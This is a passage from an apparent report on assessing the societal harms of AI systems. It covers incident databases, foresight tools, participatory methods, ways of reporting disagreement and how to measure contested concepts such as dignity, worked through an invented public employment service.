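Two language models coded the incidents. The main coder, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models' agreement was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk but 0.73–0.80 for the layer, so deciding where a harm arises is harder than deciding what type it is. Because the models come from the same family, they may make some of the same mistakes, which makes the human check especially important even though it covered only 100 incidents.

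Other rules also make slow harms harder to record. Coders count only harm that reports say has occurred, including allegations in a lawsuit but not fears about the future. An incident is one harmful event or one continuous episode, and the rules keep articles about a trend separate from reports of an event. These rules make sense for counting car crashes, but when older jobseekers get slightly fewer interviews each year, the harm has no particular date and probably no victim who knows about it. CSET's test of a direct link would also exclude many of these cases, because no single jobseeker can show that she would otherwise have got the interview.

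Such a harm may enter a database only when somebody publishes a study. The racial gap in speech recognition errors, for example, is dated 23 March 2020 in these records and classed under capability. It counts as a single incident, as does one frightening message to one student.

News coverage adds another bias. Hoffmann and Frase noted that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2023 were in English, and that the database probably favours newsworthy harms. Social media can add complaints that no journalist reports, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit comments. But Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, so complaints from jobseekers over 55 would still be hard to find. Finding no incidents is only weak evidence that a slow harm is rare.

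### Foresight

Foresight methods can be used before a harm has happened. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presented an early tool of the same name, short for Anticipating Harms of AI, which generates possible harms from a short description of a planned system.

The tool first used the language model GPT-3 to list who the system might affect, from job applicants and their families to society at large. For each of them, it then wrote 16 short scenarios, which varied in whether the system wrongly accepted or rejected someone, whether the error was repeated, whether it was especially serious, and whether the prompt named a harm. Each scenario included an unfinished sentence. For example, a reader might have to imagine being an applicant whom the system had wrongly judged unqualified, and complete "you may be harmed because…". Crowdworkers and GPT-3 each completed every scenario three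 times.

The team tested the tool on hiring, loans, content moderation, workplace messages and disease diagnosis. Only 7% of the 4,113 answers were nonsensical or did not describe a harm, but nobody checked whether the harms later occurred. In the hiring test, crowdworkers named an average of 11.1 distinct types of harm per affected party and GPT-3 named 10.9. Together they named 13.6, though some of that gain probably comes from having twice as many answers. All nine responsible AI specialists who reviewed the results found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed, but several worried that teams would have to sift through a huge list instead of thinking for themselves.

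AHA! was weaker on societal harms. Prompts describing repeated errors did not produce significantly different types of harm from prompts describing single errors, although repetition turns a small disadvantage into a large one. The difference between the prompts may have been too subtle, since in one scenario it was only "posts" instead of "a post". Every scenario also began with an error, so AHA! would have no scenario for the employment service's letters, which become uniform because the assistant works as intended.

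The Futures Wheel, an older method, doesn't depend on the system making an error. Participants write a trend in the middle of a page, ask what would happen next, and add the consequences that everyone finds plausible. They repeat the question for each consequence until they have three rings. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapted the method by making widespread use of an AI system the central trend. The study tested AI help with this and other brainstorming methods in ten workshops with 54 people. The AI help improved the assessments of a chatbot companion but not those of a system for allocating kidneys, which required more expertise. Ranking jobseekers is also fairly specialised, so the service shouldn't expect a general model to know how local employers hire.

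Newer models rarely miss a documented risk, but they also flag risks that are absent. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, rewrote 200 real incidents as descriptions of planned systems and asked GPT-OSS-120B about the risk that had materialised. The model identified the risk in 199 cases. It also flagged a risk in 32 of 120 cases that were meant to have none, and in 55 when the prompt stated that the risk did not apply. ChatGPT wrote those 120 cases, so their "no risk" labels also depended partly on a model.

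The team's own tool searches the web for evidence for and against each risk. With the second wording, it reduced the false alarms from 55 to 11 but missed 23 of the 200 real risks. In one case, it counted studies showing that accurate house price models exist as evidence against the risk of inaccurate predictions, even though such predictions had led the property company Zillow to close its home-buying business. The tool also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk, so it would tend to remove a new societal harm that nobody has studied.

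Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that two equally well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk is relevant, because the decision depends partly on which harms they care about. People therefore still have to decide which risks to keep on the list, even when a search tool can supply the evidence.

### From a list to a causal path

An entry such as "applications become more alike" does not tell an assessor what to measure. A causal path diagram divides it into conditions joined by arrows, and each arrow is a claim that one condition helps to bring about the next. For the invented employment service, the path might be:

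The assistant drafts letters in one style → jobseekers send the drafts almost unchanged → employers receive mostly similar letters → employers mark down other styles → people stop writing in those styles

Testers can establish the first condition by running the assistant. All four arrows need evidence from outside it.

| Link that needs evidence | What could provide it | What would break the link |
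|---|---|---|
| From uniform drafts to unchanged letters | A comparison of the drafts with the letters jobseekers send | Jobseekers rewrite most of the text |
| From unchanged letters to similar applications | A sample of all the letters employers receive | Most applicants don't use the service |
| From similar applications to lower marks for other styles | Employers' ratings of letters with the same content in different styles, repeated over time | Employers like a letter that stands out |
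| From lower marks to the loss of those styles | Letters and interviews collected over several years | People keep their own style despite the lower marks |

The diagram should also show other causes. Many jobseekers would use a commercial chatbot at home if the service had no assistant, so a second arrow should lead from those chatbots to the similar applications. Without this arrow, the service would blame its own assistant for a change that might have happened anyway.

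A path can be unlikely as a whole even if every step sounds convincing. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones held (an invented figure), the whole path would have a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. It makes sense to start with the link that is cheapest to check. The service already has the drafts and could ask a few hundred jobseekers for the letters they sent. If most had rewritten the drafts, the service could postpone the more expensive study of employers.

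## Involving the people affected

Jobseekers who share their letters help the service check for a harm that its assessors had already thought of. They could also point out harms that nobody has listed and say whether uniform letters bother them at all. These are three reasons to involve affected people, and each calls for a different method.

People affected by a system often know things about it that experts don't. A jobseeker may have noticed that caseworkers stopped phoning employers after the AI assistant was introduced. To collect such knowledge, assessors need to ask people with varied experiences open questions. The group doesn't have to be representative of the population, because assessors can list a harm even if only one person mentions it.

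Affected people should also have a say in decisions about them, even if they have no new information to offer. Some laws require consultation, but people have this claim even where no law does. They should have a fair chance to take part and real influence over the decision, including whether to adopt the system. A survey conducted after managers have signed the contract doesn't give them that influence.

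Finally, assessing value-laden harms requires value judgements, and affected people can help to define the harms and say which matter most. To learn which matter most, assessors need to ask everyone about the same list and collect enough answers to compare groups. Twelve good interviews might reveal a dozen new harms, but they can't show which one most jobseekers consider the worst.

### Finding people who are not users

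Users are easy to find because they have accounts. To find everyone else, an assessor can follow the causal path and ask at each arrow who acts and who is affected. For the uniform letters, this adds employers and the applicants outside the service who write their own letters. For the ranking, it adds caseworkers, the families of people who stay unemployed, and jobseekers who refuse to use the assistant. Interviewers can then ask each person who else to interview.

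A language model can draft a list of stakeholders, but someone still has to choose from it. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, showed GPT-4 a sample list for loan applications and had it write lists for hiring and disease diagnosis. The model suggested many roles, and the team kept four for each field. For hiring, these were applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. Four roles are manageable in an experiment, but the hiring list leaves out applicants' families.

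### Asking what goes wrong

Interviews suit harms that people would rather not discuss in front of others. Assessors recruit people with different experiences, ask what happened when they last used the service, and usually stop when further interviews reveal no new harms. In workshops, one person's story can remind others of their own. These groups are small. Govers and colleagues, for example, ran ten brainstorming workshops with about five people each. Local knowledge also affects what participants notice. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) found in workshops with educators in Hawai'i that the community's context shaped which AI outputs the educators considered concerning.

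A survey can put open questions to many more people. For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 295 responded. The team sought 30 people in each of ten groups, formed from five ethnic categories and two age bands. The survey took a median of 25 minutes, which at $9.67 an hour comes to about $1,200 in pay for the whole sample.

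Participants first listed uses for an AI system like the chatbots of the time, and for a much more capable one five to ten years later. Each person then chose the use that AI would change most. They described its benefits, the harms if someone misused it and the harms if it worked badly, and rated how large each effect would be. They then imagined that nobody ever developed this use, and described the harms and benefits of not having it. Finally, they decided whether anyone should develop it.

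Manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health each came up in about one in eight answers on misuse. Mun and colleagues compared the harms with Solaiman and colleagues' list and found some that were new or more detailed, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One participant expected failures of medical AI to reduce trust in medical professionals. About 17 people mentioned distrust of institutions when they discussed misuse. Only about six mentioned stalled progress, though it received the highest severity ratings.

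These harms were new only relative to one expert list. Hoffmann and Frase's framework, for example, already included loss of trust. Participants also rarely mentioned environmental harms or the labour of data workers, which experts had listed. An assessor who replaced the taxonomies with a survey would therefore add some harms but miss others.

The questions most worth copying are those about how harmful it would be not to develop a use. People's answers to these were the best predictor of their final decision, with a coefficient of 0.27 on a standardised scale. The coefficients for harm from misuse and from failure were −0.08 and −0.12, and neither differed clearly from zero. The employment service should therefore also ask what jobseekers would lose without the assistant, and what they might gain, such as more time with a caseworker.

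### Audits led by communities

Community members can also lead their own audits, in which they choose which harms to look for, test the system or collect evidence of its effects, and judge the results. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a tool for community-led audits, cites earlier work by Lam and colleagues in which people without technical training led investigations of whole systems. These participants needed support with forming hypotheses and gathering and presenting evidence. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer participants with no auditing expertise used a taxonomy and guided questions to identify concrete harms, although they worked with hypothetical scenarios.

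Professional auditors may have less reason than affected communities to look for uncomfortable results. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search engines, argues that the market for expert audits may reward those who avoid challenging the status quo. But communities often lack access to records. A group of jobseekers over 55 might discover that none of them had been invited to an interview, but they would need the service's data to find out whether the ranking was the cause.

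Communities' evidence is especially valuable where official data are poor. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty independent evaluations, published in the past ten years, of AI systems in use in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Latin America alone has 234 documented public-sector algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that no data exist on what happens to the people these systems score, because developers have no incentive to collect the data and the agencies that use the systems often lack the means. They favour audits that combine outcome data, reports from the public and experiments, none of which require access to the model's internal workings.

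An audit of a Latin American government's model shows why records alone aren't enough to assess harm. The model scored 3.9 million children for risk, and it rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors suspected that the data left out many migrant children, who often lacked a national identification number. Organisations that work with migrant families might have known about these children.

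The institutions that commissioned this audit received the report in March 2020 and never published it. An audit of a public employment system that matched jobseekers to vacancies, and had more than 25,000 people registered, also remains unpublished. Eticas, the organisation behind both audits and the paper, stands to gain if funders pay for more audits, but the people affected still cannot act on findings that are not published.

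### Ranking harms and remedies

A representative survey is the obvious way to find out how a population ranks a list of harms. Researchers draw a random sample and ask everyone in it the same closed questions. With 1,000 respondents, a percentage will usually be within about three points of the true figure, but for a subgroup of 100 the margin is about ten points, so a service that wants to know what older jobseekers think needs to recruit more of them.

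Tantalaki and colleagues asked 251 students at two European universities to judge harms on behalf of patients, applicants, developers and organisations, which takes fewer resources than consulting those groups directly. The students were mostly computer scientists aged 18 to 25. After a one-hour lecture, each student read two short scenarios in which an AI system was biased, for instance because its data left out part of the population. For each scenario, they chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' types. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the team pooled its answers with the students'.

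The harm respondents most often chose for job applicants was lost opportunities, as most experts would predict. Less predictably, 56% thought the developer of a hiring system would also lose agency or control when an employer used the system in a way its design did not allow for.

The procedure organises judgements well but is a poor way to discover societal harms. Respondents couldn't add a harm to the list, and the team had removed Shelby and colleagues' societal type because such harms are hard to trace to specific design decisions. Each scenario had only about 16 answers, so one person could move a result by six percentage points. The students were also guessing about people unlike themselves, such as a 58-year-old jobseeker, and Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that students can't replace people with direct experience.

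People can rank remedies as well as harms. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) asked 40 people in the United States to read scenarios about generative AI in the media. For each scenario, participants proposed four remedies and named who should carry them out. The researchers merged the answers into 228 proposals, and 86 other people rated these for agreement and priority. The two surveys took medians of 17 and 12 minutes, and paying participants cost about $460 in total.

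Participants most often gave responsibility to governments, technology companies and news publishers, but they also named actors that AI regulation mostly overlooks. Schools accounted for 9% of the proposals, usually to teach people how to judge AI content, and participants mentioned unions in connection with unemployment. Rating the proposals separately produced a different order from counting how often people suggested them. Only one person suggested that companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms, but raters placed it among the highest priorities for preventing loss of control.

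The researchers narrowed the subject before anyone took part. They started from ten impacts that scored highly in earlier work, and an expert on the team replaced three of them, including changing job roles, with others that seemed easier to address through policy. They later dropped some proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families discussing the news together. Both choices suit a study meant for policymakers, but participants therefore ranked only part of a longer list. The sample was also unrepresentative, and each proposal received only about 16 ratings on average.

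A Delphi study is useful when people might change their minds after hearing others' reasons. Organisers recruit people with relevant knowledge, who can include jobseekers as well as academics. Participants rate the harms anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and then rate them again, usually over two or three rounds. This produces a ranking and a record of how opinions changed. Anonymity makes it easier for a jobseeker to disagree with a professor, but repeatedly seeing the group's average can pull people towards it. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round ratings too.

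### Giving people a say

Deliberative panels, also called citizens' assemblies, come closest to giving ordinary people a part in the decision. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers draw members by lottery from those who agree to take part, aiming for a diverse group. Members study the issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such panels a permanent part of city government. A German panel on disinformation in 2024 also considered online contributions from thousands of people.

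Only 8 to 13% of people usually accept the invitation, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), so organisers who want 500 volunteers for the lottery must invite roughly 3,800 to 6,300. Larger panels cost more and are harder to run. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) argues that the right size depends on the decision, including the range of possible outcomes and how people's preferences vary.

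Panel members also need to see where the values at stake conflict. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges common values from AI ethics documents in a circle, where neighbouring values support each other and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

| Side of the circle | Values | Opposite side | Values |
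|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Privacy, security, performance | Openness | Transparency, explainability |
| Universalism | Public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment | Contestability, human control, human agency |

The framework has five steps. A team chooses the values that matter for its system, breaks each into criteria, and decides what would show that the system meets them. This evidence could be a number such as an error rate, a practice such as human review, or a document such as a consent form. The team then identifies who should take part and finds a suitable way to explain the system to each group. Yurrita and colleagues distinguish developers, auditors, experts in the field where the system is used, and decision subjects, who are the people the system makes decisions about.

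Their example is a system that accepts or rejects applications for life insurance. One way to explain a rejection is to compare the applicant with similar people in the training data, but this could expose those people's medical records. An applicant who wants an explanation and a former customer who wants privacy can each see what the other would lose.

The circle helps people discuss such conflicts but doesn't settle them, as Yurrita and colleagues recognise. Another weakness is that the team chooses the values before it works out who should take part. The employment service could instead invite jobseekers to the first step, along with neighbours and rival applicants, who aren't decision subjects.

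### Objections to participation

Consultation can be a formality that makes a finished decision look democratic. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) calls this "participation-washing". In Allegheny County in the United States, officials spent four years introducing a child-welfare tool, a process that included an external ethical review. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that the "external stakeholders" in the official evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. No official document shows that the county considered or rejected the concerns families had raised with independent researchers. Objections to having such a tool at all had dropped out of consideration before participation began.

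One remedy is to involve people earlier. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people's rights should apply when a city commissions and buys a system, not only when it asks for feedback afterwards. Another is to keep a public record of what people asked for and what changed as a result, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes. Such a record would expose managers who ignored every request, but it wouldn't stop them. If participants can't delay or reject the system, the service should describe their role as advisory.

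Critics also point out that panels can be unrepresentative. When around nine in ten people decline to join, those who accept probably have more free time or more confidence in officials. Organisers can balance a panel by age and sex, but not by traits they haven't measured. Even a perfectly random panel can miss small groups. Suppose 3% of jobseekers are deaf. A random panel of 40 would have a 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, chance of including no deaf person. An unrepresentative panel matters less when the aim is to find harms, since a separate workshop with deaf jobseekers would do that better. If the aim is to rank harms for everyone, organisers can use a representative survey to check whether the panel's priorities are widely shared.

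Participation also takes time and effort, and researchers tend to approach the same small communities repeatedly. Barnett and colleagues limited each person to 14 proposals per impact to prevent fatigue. Shorter questionnaires don't help people who have already told the same story to several agencies, so assessors should read existing complaints and earlier studies first. Sloane and colleagues want organisers to recognise participation as work, which is a good argument for paying participants. Budgets also need to cover training, translation and skilled facilitators.

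A more troubling objection is that people get used to injustice. A jobseeker who has heard nothing from employers for two years may see silence as normal and say that the assistant works fine. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to poor circumstances "adaptive preferences". An assessor can compare such answers with outcomes, tell the jobseeker how often younger applicants with similar CVs get interviews, and then ask again. But if she still says she is satisfied, the assessor shouldn't simply dismiss her answer as adaptation, because the same reasoning could be used to overrule anyone. The report should include both her view and the interview figures.

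Some disagreements will remain after any amount of discussion. Two of Mun and colleagues' participants thought people would lose useful help if nobody developed an AI system for buying groceries, but one still opposed developing it because shopping gets people out of the house and among others. More evidence about the system wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Deliberative panels typically reach high levels of agreement, but this may partly reflect a narrow question or members' reluctance to hold out. Participation can still clarify what people disagree about, but someone with the authority to decide then has to choose and explain the choice.

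### Reporting disagreement

An average rating can hide disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the mean rating of a harm is 4 if 100 people all rate it 4, but also if 50 rate it 1 and 50 rate it 7. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around the mean, is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Barnett and colleagues used the standard deviation of agreement ratings to flag contested proposals. They counted any proposal above the average of 1.5 as having lower consensus. The proposal that news publishers should limit AI in journalism had a high average priority of 2.62 out of 3, but the standard deviation of its agreement ratings was 2.22. A reader who saw only the priority score would think the proposal was popular. But readers can't tell from the standard deviation who disagrees or why.

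Majority rules also lose information. Tantalaki and colleagues' short summary keeps the harms that at least half of respondents chose or, if none reached half, the most common harm and any close behind it. When a hiring system's data left out certain groups, 47% of respondents chose stereotyping and 37% chose erasure (making a group invisible). The summary keeps stereotyping but drops erasure. The team therefore also published a full version with the count for every harm, and assessors should read that one.

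For the employment service, a useful summary would separate the groups and give each group's reasons. In this invented example, 200 people say whether uniform letters are a serious harm.

| Group | People asked | Call it a serious harm | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers who had rarely written applications | 120 | 10% | The drafts help them to apply at all |
| Jobseekers used to writing their own | 60 | 35% | The letters no longer sound like them |
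| Employers | 20 | 60% | They can't tell applicants apart |

Overall, 45 of the 200 people (22.5%) call it a serious harm. If the service had asked equal numbers from each group, the same opinions would have produced a figure of 35%. The overall percentage therefore depends partly on whom the service recruited, and anyone who later turns these answers into numerical weights will need the figures for each group. The service should also publish how many people in each group declined to answer, and any objections to the question itself, such as that nobody should rank jobseekers by machine.

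## Turning a contested concept into something measurable

The jobseekers and employers who rated the uniform letters were at least judging the same letters. If the service asked them whether it treats people with dignity, one person might think of politeness, another of privacy and a third of being free to turn down a job, so the average of their answers would not measure any one thing. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring ideas that people disagree about, such as democracy and ideology, and people assessing AI can use their methods.

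### Four levels and four processes

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published one such method in 2001, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted it to generative AI in *Position* (2025). The method has four levels, each followed by a process.

| Level | What it contains | Process that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a word | Systematisation: choosing one explicit definition and its indicators |
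| Systematised concept | The definition, the indicators and how they combine | Operationalisation: building the procedures that will produce data |
| Instruments | Questionnaires, classifiers, scoring rules | Application: using the instruments on a set of people or texts |
| Measurements | The resulting values | Interrogation: checking whether the values reflect the concept |

In practice assessors go back and forth, for example because a definition turns out to be too expensive to measure.

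The main benefit is that people can debate what dignity means separately from how to word a question, so jobseekers can join the first debate without knowing any statistics. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, defined stereotypes only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

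### A measure of lost dignity

Suppose the employment service wants to know how many jobseekers lose dignity when dealing with it. The measure below and its figures are invented.

The background concept is very broad. *A taxonomy of dignity* (Jacobson, 2009) draws on earlier literature and 64 interviews, mostly in Toronto, with marginalised people, those who provide services to them, and human rights workers. It separates human dignity, the worth everyone has simply by being human, from social dignity, which consists of self-respect and the respect people show each other. Human dignity has no quantity and nobody can destroy it, so the service can't measure its loss. Social dignity can rise and fall, and the part the service controls most directly is how it treats people.

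Loss of dignity is easier to define than dignity itself. *Social dignity for marginalized people in public healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, describes people who took dignity for granted until something threatened it. Jacobson lists 24 ways of violating dignity, from rudeness to assault, and the service's assessors choose four that an AI assistant or a hurried caseworker might commit. Under their systematised concept, a jobseeker loses dignity if the service dismisses what they say, talks down to them, treats them only as one of a group, or restricts their control over their own life, and the jobseeker experiences this as disrespectful. The last condition reflects Jacobson's finding that an act becomes a violation only when somebody interprets it as one.

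| Indicator | Question about the past three months |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | Did the assistant or a member of staff ignore what you said about your skills or needs? |
| Condescension | Did the assistant or a member of staff talk down to you? |
| Grouping | Did the assistant or a member of staff treat you as a type, such as "older worker", and not as an individual? |
| Restriction | Did the assistant or a member of staff press you to apply for a job you had said you didn't want? |

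After each "yes", the questionnaire asks whether the person found this disrespectful. Every question mentions both the assistant and the staff, so that jobseekers who deal only with the assistant are included. A Scottish survey quoted in the Scottish Government's *Devolved disability benefits* asked only people who had been in contact with staff whether "staff listened to me", a restriction that would exclude these jobseekers.

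The scoring rule gives one point for each indicator with two yeses, so a person scores from 0 to 4. Anyone who scores at least 1 counts as having lost dignity. The main result is the percentage of people who score at least 1, and the service also publishes the percentage for each indicator.

Sampling is traditionally not one of the four levels, but it determines whom the result describes. The population is all 200,000 people who used the service in a year, including 20,000 who dropped out, perhaps because of how the service treated them. Assessors pick names at random from the records and collect 1,000 answers from those who stayed and 1,000 from those who left. If 15% of those who stayed and 40% of those who left report a loss of dignity, pooling the answers would give 27.5%. But those who left make up only a tenth of the population, so the right figure is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%,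 or 35,000 people. The margin of error from sampling is about two percentage points, though people who refuse to answer could still bias the result.

Real benefits agencies tend to ask more directly. Social Security Scotland's *Client Satisfaction Survey 2024 2025 Summary Report* (2025) found that 79% of respondents believed the agency had treated them with dignity. Asking this question is cheap and lets people apply their own idea of dignity, but a fall to 70% wouldn't show what had gone wrong. The figure also depends on who answered. About a third of respondents had applied for the main adult disability benefit and fewer than 1% had experience of a payment for young people starting work, so it is weak evidence of how young jobseekers feel they are treated.

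### Seven ways to test validity

No true dignity score exists for assessors to compare their result with. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several kinds of evidence about validity, which they call lenses, and the dignity measure could fail on any of them.

| Lens | What it asks | A result that would count against the dignity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and questions look reasonable? | Jobseekers who read the questionnaire can't tell what "treat you as a type" means |
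| Content | Does the measure cover the important parts of the concept, and only those? | Jobseekers say the worst part is constant suspicion of cheating, which has no indicator |
| Convergent | Do results resemble those of proven measures of the same or a similar concept? | People with high scores do no worse than others on an established scale of respectful treatment |
| Discriminant | Do results differ from measures of other concepts? | Scores merely reflect whether people found a job |
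| Predictive | Do results predict something outside the measure that should be related to it? | People with high scores are no more likely to complain or miss their next appointment |
| Hypothesis | Do results confirm what researchers already know about the concept? | People who depend on the service for their rent report no more violations than those with savings |
| Consequential | What does the act of measuring lead to? | Caseworkers stop giving frank advice so that nobody feels pressed |

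The sixth test relies on Jacobson's finding that violations are more likely when one side is vulnerable and the other has more power. If the measure failed this test, either the questions or the definition could be at fault. To find out which, assessors could try the same definition with a different instrument, such as interviews.

A dignity measure is probably most likely to fail on discriminant validity. In the Scottish survey, 79% felt that the agency had treated them with dignity, 80% with respect and 76% with fairness. The agency may do equally well on all three, or most people may have given one general verdict three times. Researchers could tell which by comparing each person's three answers, but not from the totals alone. A dignity measure also needs to be distinct from satisfaction. The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reports that 87% of its customers were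 satisfied in 2024/25, but someone who receives the right payment on time may be satisfied even if an official treated them with contempt.

Stigma can also distort the result. In Social Care Today's *Survey of stigma around social security in Scotland* (2026), 39% of respondents agreed that applying for benefits would make them feel less positive about themselves. A question about self-respect would pick up this feeling even if the service treated everybody perfectly. The invented questionnaire reduces the problem by asking about events, but a jobseeker who already feels ashamed may still be quicker to see a small slight as disrespectful. The service should therefore publish how many people reported each event as well as how many minded it.

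A measure that passes these tests in one setting may not be valid in another, such as a hospital. There is also no fixed point at which a measure becomes valid enough. Wallach and colleagues say only that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

### Reliability

A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Assessors can test this by asking the same people about the same three months twice, two weeks apart. Suppose that, of 200 people, 30 report a loss of dignity both times, 140 report none either time, and 30 change their answer, 15 in each direction. The two rounds agree in 85% of cases, but because most people report no loss, 65% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The overall percentage is stable, at 22.5% in both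 rounds, but a third of those who reported a loss the first time did not report it the second time, so the service shouldn't use the answers to decide which individuals deserve an apology.

Another common check is whether the answers to different questions correlate. It works well when one underlying condition causes all the answers, as an illness causes its symptoms. Here the loss of dignity consists of the four violations, and a jobseeker can suffer one without the others, so a weak correlation between them is no reason to drop a question.

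A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, asking people how many letters they received from the service might produce very consistent answers that have nothing to do with dignity.

### Concepts that describe and judge

Even a measure of dignity that passes every test rests on a value judgement, because dignity is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone's treatment undignified says something about what happened and condemns it, whereas calling it "bad", a thin concept, condemns it without describing much. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that intelligence is also a thick concept, since measuring it involves assessing which behaviour is desirable.

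In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018) defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. For example, "The assistant increased the loss of dignity among older jobseekers" is a mixed claim, but "The assistant increased the number of older jobseekers who received fewer than three replies" is not.

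The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could stay neutral by estimating how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. Following Nagel, the service could report, "If losing dignity means experiencing at least one of these four violations, the assistant increased it." Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition. Adopting the community's own definition doesn't help when its members disagree, and testing every definition is impossible. Leaving the choice to philosophers fails too, because value judgements recur throughout a study, and researchers learn things about values from the facts they study. Developmental psychologists, for instance, consider attachment crucial to a child's wellbeing partly because they know how institutional care harms orphans.

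These replies show that the conditional wording doesn't make the choice of definition neutral, but it is still worth using because it tells readers that a choice was made. Alexandrova warns of two dangers in mixed claims: imposing values that the people under study have good reason to reject, and failing to notice that a measure contains values at all. A British Treasury economist illustrated the second danger by telling a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

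Alexandrova proposes three rules in response. Researchers should first state the values in their measures, then check whether the finding holds under rival definitions, and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. Under the second rule, if the assistant increases both the number of people who report a violation and the number who found it disrespectful, the service needn't settle which definition is better. But sometimes the definition changes the result. Alexandrova cites research showing that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing, so whether growth makes people better off depends on which of the two counts as wellbeing.

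### Who should write the definition

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, argue that when research is close to policy, researchers should define thick concepts together with the people they measure, which they call coproduction. They value what affected people know, but they also stress the power that a definition carries. A definition of wellbeing can change which services people receive, and officials may even make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit.

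One project worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure whether its clients were thriving. A survey of the charity's users drew 1,550 responses. A working group with equal numbers of people who had experienced financial insecurity, charity staff and academics then conducted 23 interviews and agreed on a definition of thriving. Twelve more people with experience of hardship reviewed the definition and mostly asked for clearer language. It then went back to the charity's users in a second survey. The project paid its partners for their time.

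The result was a detailed account of thriving and some possible questions, but no validated scale. People can therefore write a definition together, but it remains unclear whether they can turn it into a sound measure. Technical requirements may also override their choices. Alexandrova and Fabian point out that health researchers often consult patients at the start, then drop a question the patients consider vital because its statistical properties are poor. The same could happen to a question about suspicion that jobseekers had fought to include.

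Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects more fundamentally that a measure built around people's values may often never become a proper quantity. Early scales of earthquake intensity, for example, used effects that people cared about, such as damage and panic, which residents reported. But nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 equalled the step from 5 to 7. Seismologists achieved a true quantity only by redefining an earthquake's size as something physical at its source. The new figure was of little use for mapping local danger, and seismologists later had to revive the intensity scales.

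This case from physics gives a good reason not to treat the 0–4 dignity score as a quantity, though one case can't show that coproduction always fails. Someone with four violations hasn't necessarily lost twice as much dignity as someone with two. The number of people who report a violation avoids this problem because it is an ordinary count, so assessors can subtract one year's count from another's.

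Assessors can instead take their definition from philosophy. *Beyond Risk* (Fourie, 2025) starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that freedom and responsibility belong together and rest on human dignity. Drawing on later thinkers, it divides freedom into capability, the internal conditions that enable people and institutions to act, and opportunity, the absence of external constraints. It takes 14 domains, such as health, employment and socio-economic equality, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. For each domain, assessors rate significance (−2 to +2), the number of people affected (1 to 5) and likelihood (1 to 5), then multiply the three ratings. The overall score is the sum of these products.

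With invented ratings, the employment service might score 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 on employment because the assistant probably helps 200,000 people a little. It might score −1 × 2 × 4 = −8 on equality because the ranking very likely harms 30,000 older jobseekers. The sum is +1, which looks like almost no effect. The rating for the number of people also compresses large differences. An effect on 11,000 people rates a 2 and an effect on 9 million rates a 4, so the score only doubles when about 800 times as many people are affected. Fourie presents the method as a first step, warns that the score isn't objective and tells policymakers to look at the separate domains.

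With such a definition, the same headings work in many countries without a new consultation each time. Affected people, developers and experts fill in Fourie's form separately, and policymakers compare the answers. But affected people can't change the headings, and none of the 14 is dignity, even though Kant's argument depends on it. For a specific worry about one service, a definition written with jobseekers would be better.

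### Objections to numbers

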